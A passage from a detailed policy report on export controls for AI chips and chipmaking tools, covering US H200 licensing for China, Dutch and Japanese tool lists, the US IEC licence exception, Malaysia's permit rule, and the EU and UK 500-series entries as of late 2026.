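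A much larger change followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip on the list, in China in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, comes in just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is well above the first. The conditions include the following:

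- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which prevents companies from designing a new one for China under these terms.
- Sales to China do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter names remote users from China and seven other places.
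- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwan must pass through the US first. This makes the testing possible, and probably also the fee, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but the government can charge a tariff when the chips arrive.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a Bureau press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve these sales faster. If that is right, review in practice has been more favourable than "case by case" implies.

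The technical thresholds of 3A090 stayed the same throughout. Exporting an H200 to China required a licence before January 2026 and still does. The list lets the government refuse licences, and the government can be strict or generous in granting them without changing the entry.

### The worldwide rule and the position in December 2026

The list of destinations has changed more often than the list of chips. In 2022 the license requirement applied to China. A year later the Bureau extended it to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it feared that chips would be resold. The Bureau also extended it to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operate, so that a Chinese cloud company could not avoid the requirement by building its data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding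 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control exports of the most advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export them to any country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It limited most countries to a total of 790 million TPP each between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, outside special arrangements for approved companies. The Bureau argued that Chinese firms were already buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. Chip companies and allied governments were among those who objected to limits on countries that had done nothing wrong.

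Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it. The new rule also added five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of resale, and a separate control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

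For a data-centre chip in 3A090.a, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Destination or buyer | Licence required? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for H200-class chips that meet the conditions |
| Other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Companies with headquarters or a parent in any of these places, wherever they operate | Yes | Presumption of denial |
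| Other countries covered since 2023 | Yes | Presumption of approval under the 2023 rule |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American-owned companies whose suppliers report the sales | Depends on the buyer |
| Most other countries, including Germany and Japan | Usually not | Not applicable |

One part of the January 2025 rule is still in effect. Morrison Foerster points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to every country. An AI chip that TSMC sends from Taiwan to Germany is therefore subject to US rules, although the sale normally needs no licence. If the German buyer later wants to resell the chip to China, it must apply for a US licence.

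## Which other supplier countries have listed them?

The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking tools that American companies cannot replace, and both have required export licences for advanced models since 2023. The Netherlands also listed AI training chips in December 2024, almost a year before the EU did. Canada and Australia have adopted some of the same tool controls as the United States. Malaysia requires a permit for AI chips, but only those of American origin. For several other suppliers, including South Korea and Taiwan, it is not confirmed whether their lists go beyond Wassenaar's for these goods.

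### The Dutch list

The Netherlands is home to ASML and to ASM International, a leading maker of tools for atomic layer deposition. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, then asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to take similar steps. The Dutch government listed items of its own under Article 9 of the EU regulation, and its first order took effect on 1 September 2023.

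That order, published in the government gazette as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), covers the best immersion scanners, which are lithography machines that sweep light across a mask. It sets K at 0.25 in the MRF formula, which brings these scanners under the 45 nm limit. The order also covers reactors that grow silicon and silicon-germanium layers at 685 °C or below, two kinds of deposition tool, and pellicles, the films that protect EUV masks from dust. Specially designed components of these tools also need a licence, which matters for machines that run for decades on spare parts.

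The order applies to every destination outside the EU and does not mention China. In the explanatory note, the government argues that chips made with the tools can contribute to advanced weapons, so officials need to check the buyer and the intended use before a tool leaves the country. The government expected 24 licence applications initially and about 20 a year afterwards. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, cited national security and said companies needed time to adapt to the new rules, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

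The government then added items in three steps, and many of its controls later moved to the EU list.

| In force | Main items added | Where the control is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, silicon epitaxy reactors, two kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles | EU list since November 2025 |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch list |
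| 1 December 2024 | AI training chips, advanced etching tools, EUV masks, electron microscopes for imaging chips, quantum computers | EU list since November 2025 |
| 1 April 2025 | Cleaning tools, seven more kinds of deposition tool, upgrades that make scanners faster, inspection and metrology tools, software for optimising DUV masks | Dutch list, though the EU list gained some similar entries in November 2026 |

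Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024) lists AI chips under entry 3A901.a.16. A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of 6,000 or more and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The United States had dropped its transfer-rate condition a year earlier, after Nvidia avoided it with the A800 and H800. The Dutch entry would not have covered either of those chips, or the A100, whose TPP is 4,992, but it did cover the H100 and later Nvidia chips such as the B300. The wording may have come from international negotiations that began while the first American rule was still in force, although nothing in the order confirms this.

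In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the trade minister defended the order partly on commercial grounds. The minister argued that other countries had announced or introduced similar measures, so Dutch controls could help keep competition fair. That argument works only if the other countries' entries match the Dutch ones, as they did for most of the order's items. The Dutch gave many items the same numbers as the American entries, such as 3B903 for the microscopes and 4A906 for quantum computers.

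The April 2025 additions followed an American update of 2 December 2024. Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, said that they covered only a very limited number of technologies and goods, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025). The order itself, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), reaches well beyond lithography:

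- **Inspection tools** need a licence if they can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers and use one of four listed technologies, such as light with a wavelength below 400 nm. Leading chipmakers deal with defects below 10 nm, according to van Gerven's *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025), so the control also covers tools some way behind the best.
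- **Metrology tools** that measure alignment or focus need one if they measure alignment to within 0.5 nm and have one of two further features. One is a design that fits into the machine that coats and develops the wafer.
- **Deposition tools** include those for films of molybdenum and ruthenium, and for insulating films in holes at least 50 times as deep as they are wide. Memory chips store charge in such holes, so this control could affect Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory.
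- **Scanner upgrades** need a licence if they raise the number of wafers a listed scanner can process per hour by at least 1%.

A faster scanner partly makes up for the extra exposures that a factory needs without EUV, and companies could otherwise have sold the improvement separately from the machine. The order has separate entries for software and know-how related to the listed scanners, deposition tools and cleaning tools, but not for software and know-how related to the inspection and metrology tools.

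### What remains on the Dutch list

In November 2025 the EU added every item in the December 2024 Dutch order, including AI chips, to its common list, and the Dutch government repealed that order. The government also deleted five items from its older tool order, among them the best immersion scanners. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) contains the remaining items, which are the scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and the equipment and software added in April 2025.

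*Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), a May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, records that the tool order still applied. According to Global Sanctions, the EU's July 2026 compilation of national lists includes Dutch entries for lithography, deposition, etching and metrology equipment. The etching entry is probably the Dutch one for equipment that removes oxides and contamination from surfaces without liquids, since the advanced etching tools had already moved to the EU list.

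The Dutch list may have shrunk again since then. AEB reports that the EU's November 2026 update added tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers, which overlap with the Dutch entries. In 2025 the Dutch government removed its own entries once the EU had adopted equivalents, but whether it has done so this time is not confirmed.

A Dutch order applies only to exports from the Netherlands, so it matters which list an item is on. After November 2025, a German chipmaker selling a used scanner with an overlay of 2 nm to a buyer in China would not have needed a licence under either the EU list or the Dutch order. Germany's national entries in the May 2026 notice cover advanced etching tools and electron microscopes but no scanners. German officials could still have required a licence under Article 10, by relying on the Dutch list, or under a catch-all. The gap hardly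 matters for new machines, since ASML ships them from the Netherlands.

### Overlay and the 1970i and 1980i

ASML's newer and older immersion scanners have the same wavelength and numerical aperture, so the MRF formula gives 36 nm for all of them. Governments that want to treat the models differently need another parameter, and the United States and the Netherlands both chose overlay.

Overlay is the error in placing a new pattern on top of one already on the wafer. ASML's scanners have two wafer tables, or chucks, and the Dutch order uses "dedicated chuck overlay", the error when the same machine prints both patterns with the wafer on the same chuck. The error is usually larger when a factory prints successive layers on different machines.

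The effect is easiest to see in multiple patterning. Suppose a factory splits a dense set of lines between two masks, and each line and gap should be 19 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 20.5 nm. With an error of 2.4 nm, they alternate between 16.6 and 21.4 nm. Uneven gaps make the chip's electrical behaviour less predictable, and if two lines touch, the circuit fails. A larger overlay error tends to reduce the share of working chips, but there is no sharp point at which advanced chips become impossible to make.

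The 2023 Dutch order required a licence for a scanner only if its overlay was 1.50 nm or less. The NXT:2000i, which ASML specifies at about 1.4 nm, needed a licence. The older NXT:1980i, specified at about 1.6 nm, was exempt, as was the still older 1970i. Chipmakers have used the 1980i to make 7 nm chips, so the first Dutch limit left out a machine useful for making AI processors.

The United States restricted shipments of ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines to China before the Netherlands did. Its October 2023 rules required ASML to get a US licence to ship either machine from the Netherlands to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, although Dutch law did not yet require one.

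Washington claimed control over exports of the machines only until the exporting country listed them itself. The Netherlands did so in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published on 6 September 2024 and in force the next day. ASML announced that it would now apply to the Dutch rather than the US government for licences to export both models. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* describes the change as bringing Dutch controls on two mid-range ASML products into line with American ones.

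The new entry also covered more sales than the American claim. A 1980i for a Chinese factory making older kinds of chip had not needed an American licence, but it now needed a Dutch one, as did a 1980i for a buyer in Taiwan or the United States. The Dutch government expected only nine licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. It justified the entry by saying that the machines could contribute to military applications, and did not mention the American rule.

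The Dutch government mainly gained the power to decide on each sale itself, and ASML could now deal with its own government. The US government lost its direct say over these sales, but it gained a control that Dutch customs officers could enforce. The arrangement depends on the two governments reaching similar decisions, because a list entry leaves the Dutch free to approve a sale that the Americans would have refused.

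### Japan

Japan's toolmakers cover more steps of chipmaking than Dutch toolmakers do, so Japan's first list of advanced tools was broader than the Dutch list. Tokyo Electron makes tools for coating, etching, deposition and cleaning, Screen specialises in cleaning, and Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells more than a few immersion scanners.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. The rules define tools by the technology they use or by a performance threshold, according to an English translation in CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* counts 23 types of tool: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing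 and inspection. Japan therefore controlled some cleaning and inspection tools almost two years before the Netherlands did. METI also extended its controls to software designed for using the newly listed items, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023).

Japan's list entries apply to every destination and don't name China, but the procedure depends on the buyer's location. Exporters need an individual licence for each sale to China but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

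Japan added more items in 2024. By 17 September of that year, the United States had recognised Japanese controls on chips that work near absolute zero, electron microscopes for imaging chips, quantum computers, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors. It is not confirmed whether Japan has since listed AI training chips. The American record does not show whether it has, because the United States never included such chips in that recognition process.

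Japanese and Dutch controls were weaker than the American ones in other ways. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that neither country would stop its citizens from supporting advanced chip factories in China, introduce an equivalent of the Entity List, or restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers. According to CSIS, a licence requirement often amounted to a ban in the United States but not always elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume that licence applications should be denied.

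The long notice before the controls took effect also weakened them. Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023, four months before the Japanese rules applied and almost six months before the Dutch ones did. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase may reflect ordinary growth in Chinese factories, but the timing suggests that buyers were stockpiling. The Dutch government later shortened the notice, and its September 2024 entry applied one day after publication.

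### The American reward for matching entries

On 6 September 2024, the United States introduced a licence requirement for exports of certain chipmaking tools, quantum technology and 3D printers to all countries, including allies. It also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that had "implemented equivalent technical controls", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

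For example, an American company can use the exception to ship a listed etching tool to a factory in Germany without a licence. The German owner can later sell the tool to a buyer in Japan without US permission, because the exception also covers movements among recognised countries. In 2024 the exception did not cover a South Korean buyer of the same tool, because the United States had not recognised South Korea. The exception saves American exporters and their foreign customers paperwork and delay, which gives companies abroad a reason to ask their own governments for matching entries.

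Recognition works item by item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) names eleven countries, but one of them is the United States itself. The rows most relevant to advanced chips are these:

| US entry | Item | Other countries recognised by 17 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.1.a and c.1.c | Advanced dry etching tools | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain |
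| 3B903 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips | The same ten |
| 3E905 | Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | The same ten |
| 3B904 | Testers for wafers near absolute zero | Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy |
| 3B001.q | EUV masks | Britain, Finland, Italy |

Britain, Finland and Italy appear in every row of the full document. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) notes that few countries qualified. Denmark, Finland and Japan joined only on 17 September, three weeks after the others became eligible. The Netherlands was missing because its matching order did not take effect until December.

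The controls on etching tools show how closely the texts agree. The Dutch and German entries both repeat the American threshold for selectively removing silicon-germanium. They also cover tools that cut straight down and combine a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled heating or cooling elements. An exporter who has classified a tool under one list can be fairly confident of its status under the other. Governments achieved this uniformity without a decision by Wassenaar, which was meant to provide it.

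However, the exception does not cover AI training chips or scanners. Such a reward would have had little value for AI chips, because American companies usually need no licence to send them to countries such as Germany and Japan. For scanners, the United States already offered a different reward by giving up its own claim to license them. Its December 2024 exemption for tools from 33 countries went further, because some of those countries had not yet matched all the US entries.

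It is hard to tell how much the licence exception changed other governments' behaviour. France adopted its order on quantum computers and chip equipment in February 2024, seven months before the exception existed, and most of the other recognised countries must also have prepared their rules in advance. The exception probably rewarded existing cooperation more than it brought in new participants. It may still discourage recognised countries from dropping an entry, since their companies would lose access to the simpler procedure.

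### The other suppliers

A toolmaker can sometimes avoid a national control by exporting from another country. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. According to CSIS, Japanese companies responded by legally moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Toolmakers could do the same. ASM International builds most of its machines in Singapore and South Korea, and the Dutch order does not apply to finished machines shipped from there. The order does apply to some of the know-how the company sends from the Netherlands to make them.

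Taiwan and South Korea make processors and memory, while companies in Singapore and Malaysia package, trade or operate large numbers of chips. Israel has specialised makers of metrology tools. All the countries below except Malaysia either belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or keep semiconductor controls close to its list, so the table shows only controls that go beyond that list. "Not confirmed" means that an entry may or may not exist.

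| Country | AI chip entry | Tool entries beyond Wassenaar | Exempt from the December 2024 US rules on foreign-made tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Not confirmed | Yes: 23 types since 23 July 2023, with additions in 2024 | Yes |
| Canada | Not confirmed | Yes: advanced dry etching tools and electron microscopes, recognised by the US from 27 August 2024 | Yes |
| Australia | Not confirmed | Yes: the same tools, recognised from the same date | Yes |
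| Norway | Not confirmed | Not confirmed, though it changed its controls on advanced technologies in 2024 | Yes |
| Switzerland | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes |
| South Korea | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Taiwan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Singapore | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Malaysia | Permit rule for US-origin chips since July 2025, threshold not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
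| India | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |
| Israel | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | No |

The evidence for Canada and Australia is indirect, because it comes from the American decision to recognise their controls and not from their own lists. It is still fairly strong, since the United States recognised their controls only for items where the technical controls were equivalent. For the etching tools, equivalent controls would have the same thresholds as the Dutch and German texts.

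A country's absence from the American document is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the United States had not recognised any matching controls there by mid-September 2024. The country might have listed the items later, or had an entry that the United States did not consider equivalent. A "yes" in the last column does not prove that a country has its own entries either. Switzerland, for example, was exempt from the December 2024 rules but was not among the countries recognised that September.

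South Korea has a reason to add entries. The US rules of December 2024 applied to South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory even when a company shipped them to China directly from South Korea. CSIS says South Korea could be exempted in the future if it adopts equivalent controls. Its government would then decide on these sales itself, as the Dutch government does for the 1980i, but it would also take political responsibility for restricting exports to China, a major market for Samsung and SK Hynix.

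South Korea and Taiwan can also restrict some transfers without a control list entry. South Korea has used a law on protecting industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when it had no direct link to weapons. Taiwan uses several laws outside its export control system to limit the support its citizens and companies give the Chinese chip industry. Such laws can keep a production method or an experienced engineer from reaching a Chinese factory, but they are not designed for the routine licensing of finished chips.

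### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Malaysia has many data centres and a large chip-packaging industry, and American officials have worried that traders there resell AI chips to China. In July 2025 the Malaysian government began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. It imposed the requirement under the catch-all provision of its Strategic Trade Act while it was still considering whether to add the chips to its list of strategic items. The trade ministry gave the chips the code 3U090 that year, which resembles the American 3A090 but does not make them an ordinary list entry.

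An ordinary control list entry depends on what a chip can do. The EU's entry covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, regardless of origin. The Malaysian rule depends on origin, so a Chinese processor from Huawei needs no permit under it, however fast. Origin is also harder to establish than speed, since an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan may reach Malaysia inside a server from a third country. The rule can work only if Malaysian officials treat such chips as American because of their design or because US export rules apply to them.

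The permit rule still helps enforce American controls. Reselling an Nvidia chip from Malaysia to China already required a US licence, but American officials cannot search a shipment in a Malaysian port. Malaysian customs officers can, and the permit rule gives them a Malaysian law to enforce. For the chips that smugglers most want, that may matter more than whether the rule would also cover a Chinese or European processor.

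## What do the EU and UK lists now cover?

Since 15 November 2025 the EU has required a licence to export AI chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, computers that contain them, and many of the tools for making advanced chips. Britain adopted matching entries a month later. The EU's 2025 text covers Nvidia's H100 and its successors, but not the older A100 or the H20. The EU added more chips and tools on 20 November 2026, and similar British changes were due to take effect on 1 December.

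### The British and Finnish forerunners

Several European governments listed AI chips before the EU did. Britain's entry, PL9013.a.4, took effect on 1 April 2024 under the UK Government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Finland adopted entry 3A901.c the same year in its national control list, *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024).

Both governments used the same two conditions, which the Dutch also adopted that December. A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of 6,000 or more and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. The transfer rate included both directions and every connection except those to volatile memory. The British and Finnish texts even share a worked example, a chip with two processors that each perform 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

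TPP = 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

The shared example suggests that both governments copied a common draft, probably one that Wassenaar members had discussed.

These entries also required exporters to count "primitive computational units", which include artificial neurons and circuits that calculate with light or analogue signals. An analogue unit has no bit length, so the exporter multiplied its speed by 8.

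The 2024 entries defined bit length ambiguously, as the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips often multiply short numbers but add up the results in a longer format to limit rounding errors. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs, which gives a TPP of 4,992. If the exporter used the 32-bit format of the results instead, the TPP would be 19,968. Officials probably intended the lower figure, which the United States used to set its threshold just below the A100. The EU's 2025 text removes the ambiguity by counting only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

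### The EU's chip entry

In 3A501.a.16, the EU kept Finland's threshold of 6,000 but dropped the transfer rate. As under the American rule, exporters ignore any speed a chip gains by skipping zeros in a matrix.

The European Commission also placed a reference to the new entry directly under the old item for "neural network integrated circuits". This supports the narrow reading of the old item, because the EU would hardly have needed a new entry if the old one already covered AI chips.

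Entry 4A507 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain a listed chip. Two general notes to the EU list make evasion harder:

- The list applies to used goods as well as new ones, so it covers second-hand GPUs.
- An exporter should not defeat a control by shipping a listed component inside an unlisted product. Officials look at whether the component is the product's principal element and whether someone could feasibly remove it.

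Another note helps makers of civilian products, because it gives a chip specially designed for other equipment the same control status as that equipment. The note applies to AI chips, but not to the neighbouring item for chips that work near absolute zero. A processor designed for one maker's cars might therefore escape control, although 4A507 could still cover the car's computer. The note does not help makers of data-centre GPUs, because 4A507 covers the servers they go into.

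The EU also controls the designs of listed chips. Entry 3E001 covers the know-how required to develop or produce items in section 3A, which includes AI chips. A European company would therefore appear to need a licence to send the layout of such a chip to TSMC in Taiwan, even if no one has made the chip yet.

### Which chips need a licence?

The table compares seven Nvidia chips under the current American entry, the Finnish entry and the EU's 2025 text. TPP and transfer rates come from Nvidia's datasheets. The transfer rate includes the chip's ordinary connection to the server and any NVLink connections.

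| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | US entry | Finnish entry | EU entry, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | No | Probably not | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| L40S | 5,864 | 64 | Yes | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 128 | Yes | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | Yes | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

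"Probably not" reflects the doubt about bit length. If officials counted the 32-bit results, both the A100 and the H20 would meet the Finnish test.

The H800 shows why the EU was right to drop the transfer-rate criterion. Nvidia gave the chip slower connections to avoid the first American rule, and these also kept it outside the British and Finnish entries.

Dropping the transfer rate also brought the RTX 5090 gaming graphics card under control. The card is too fast for the American exemption for gaming chips. The EU has no such exemption, so a German shop needs a licence to send one to a customer in China.

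The L40S, a data-centre GPU with no NVLink connections, falls just short of the EU threshold. It is less suitable than the H100 for training large models but useful for running finished ones. The A100 is well below the threshold, although companies trained many of the leading models of 2021 and 2022 on it.

Putting several of these chips in a server does not change the result, because 4A507 depends on whether the computer contains a listed chip, not on its total speed. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of almost 40,000, but none of the chips is listed. The server also falls below the Wassenaar limit for fast computers.

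A German company that wants to resell A100s to China still needs a US licence, but the EU list has no entry that German customs could use to stop the shipment. Customs would have to rely on a catch-all control or act on information from the US. The EU list does cover H100s, so customs can ask to see the EU licence for those.

### What the missing density test means

The EU's 2025 text has no counterpart to the American density test, so a designer could avoid the entry by dividing a fast processor into smaller chips.

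If a company split the H100 design into three equal parts, each part would have a TPP of 15,832 / 3 = 5,277 and an area of about 271 mm². The performance density would stay at 19.4, far above the US limit of 5.92, so each part would need a US licence. But each part's TPP would be below the EU threshold of 6,000.

If the company joins the three parts in one package before export, officials would probably treat the package as a single "multichip integrated circuit". The exporter would then add up the processing units, reach 15,832 and need a licence. The EU entries do not cover the parts if the company ships them separately or mounts them as separate chips on one board.

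A real chip like this would be slower than an H100, because data takes longer to travel between chips than within one. But a buyer who cannot get the H100 may accept the lower speed. The gap also affects ordinary products such as the L40S. Its density is about 9.6, so the United States would list it even if its TPP were much lower.

Leaving out density makes the EU rule easier to apply, because the exporter needs only a speed from the datasheet. The American calculation also requires the chip's area, which manufacturers do not always publish. A density test can also affect small consumer chips, which is one reason the United States needed its exemption for gaming products.

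The gap has had little practical effect so far, because American rules cover almost every advanced chip made outside China. It would matter more if the United States loosened its controls and European governments wanted to keep theirs. They could still refuse a licence for an H100, but their lists would not cover several less powerful chips that together provide the same computing power.

### The chipmaking tools

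The EU's entries for chipmaking tools closely match the gaps in Wassenaar's entry 3B001. Entry 3B501 covers these tools and their specially designed components and accessories. The last column shows whether Britain had a similar national control before December 2025.

| EU entry | What it covers | Earlier British control? |
|---|---|---|
| 3B501.a.4 | Reactors that grow silicon or silicon-germanium layers below 685 °C and have a chamber for cleaning the wafer first | No |
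| 3B501.f | Lithography machines with a wavelength below 193 nm, or with an MRF of 45 nm or less at K = 0.25 and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | No |
| 3B501.k | Advanced dry etching tools | Yes |
| 3B501.l | Finished EUV masks for chips outside 3A001 | Yes |
| 3B501.m | Pellicles for EUV masks | No |
| 3B501.n | Advanced deposition tools | No |
| 3B503 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips | Yes |
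| 3E505 | Know-how for making gate-all-around transistors | Yes |

The overlay limit leaves out ASML's older 1970i and 1980i scanners, as the first Dutch order did. The mask entry covers finished EUV masks for AI chips, which the Wassenaar list does not.

The deposition paragraph is the longest. Like the American one, it defines most tools by the manufacturing step they can perform:

- **Contacts and wiring.** The paragraph covers several ways of depositing tungsten, cobalt and ruthenium. Copper wires conduct poorly when they are only a few nanometres wide, so chipmakers use these metals in some of the smallest connections.
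- **Transistor gates.** Some atomic layer deposition tools need a licence if they can deposit titanium aluminium carbide, a material that helps set the voltage at which a transistor switches on.
- **Insulation.** The paragraph covers plasma tools that can fill gaps less than 25 nm wide without leaving holes. The insulating material must have a dielectric constant below 3.3. A low value reduces the electrical interference between neighbouring wires.
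- **Combined steps.** Some tools need a licence because they clean a surface and deposit metal on it without exposing the wafer to air, which would contaminate the connection.

This approach makes classification harder. An exporter can look up a scanner's wavelength, but a deposition tool may perform different steps depending on its gases, chambers and settings. The entry defines equipment mostly by what it was designed to do, so a licensing officer may need the maker's engineering documents.

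The electron microscopes in 3B503 can photograph a chip's layers so that a competitor can reconstruct its design, and entry 3D507 covers software for turning the images into a circuit layout. The EU exempts microscopes built to accept the standard wafer carriers that factories use, so 3B503 does little to restrict the inspection of wafers during production.

Software for using the listed epitaxy, lithography, etching and deposition tools also needs a licence, under 3D002.

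### Did the Commission have the power to add these items?

Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation lets the Commission add items by delegated act only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes, according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*.

For the 500-series, the European Commission relied on the commitments that member states reported on 23 May 2025. According to recital 3 of its regulation, the states had accepted these commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

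The wording of Article 17 gives this some support, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted rather than decisions that a regime has adopted. Wassenaar members can promise to control more than the common list requires, and Article 17 does not expressly require all 42 to make the same promise.

But a commitment accepted "as members" would normally be one that the organisation's members had agreed among themselves. If any parallel promise is enough, EU governments can give the Commission the power to list an item by promising to control it, and the condition in Article 17 would restrict the Commission very little. The recital also does not identify who else made the commitments. Cyprus, an EU state, does not belong to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" may be there to cover such problems.

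The Commission's reading is defensible, but a court could reject it. A company refused a licence for a 500-series item could challenge the entry in a national court, which could refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The route is politically safer. The European Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025, only 13 days after the member states' statement, and consulted national experts a week later. The text must have been largely ready by then. Neither institution blocked the regulation in the two months it had to do so. Hogan Lovells reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, presented the new list as a significant move away from relying on international consensus.

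The Commission's power to update the list was also limited to five years from 9 September 2021, and it had to report on its use of that power at least nine months before the period ended. In its report, dated 24 July 2026 and more than seven months late, the Commission asked for a tacit extension, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It adopted the next update on 14 September 2026, a few days after the original period ended, so the current list's validity also depends on that extension.

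### Britain's 2025 amendments

Britain replaced its own entries for emerging technologies with the EU's 500-series on 16 December 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice from the British licensing office, gives the main reason as alignment with Northern Ireland, where EU controls apply directly. Without the change, a company with sites in Belfast and Manchester would have had to check its products against two lists.

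The EU entries took effect in Northern Ireland on 15 November, so exporters there needed a licence for an H800 a month before exporters in Great Britain did.

The Export Control Joint Unit describes the AI chip control as an existing entry that moved from PL9013.a.4 to 3A501.a.16. If the new wording follows the EU's, as the aim of alignment implies, the move also extended the control to chips such as the H800 by removing the transfer-rate condition. It would also have removed analogue processors from the control, because the EU entry counts only digital processing units. That loss is small for now because companies have mostly sold analogue AI chips for small devices, with speeds far below the threshold.

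The tool controls changed more. Britain already listed advanced etching tools and EUV masks, but its controls on immersion scanners, pellicles, silicon epitaxy and advanced deposition were new.

### The November 2026 updates

The EU's next list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. The table combines the changes to chips and chipmaking tools that AEB and The Brussels Times reported from the Commission's announcement.

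| Subject | EU list of November 2025 | Reported additions in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more | More advanced computing chips, including some with one or more digital processing units, and electronic assemblies |
| Deposition | Tungsten, cobalt, some ruthenium and other materials | Molybdenum and more ruthenium tools |
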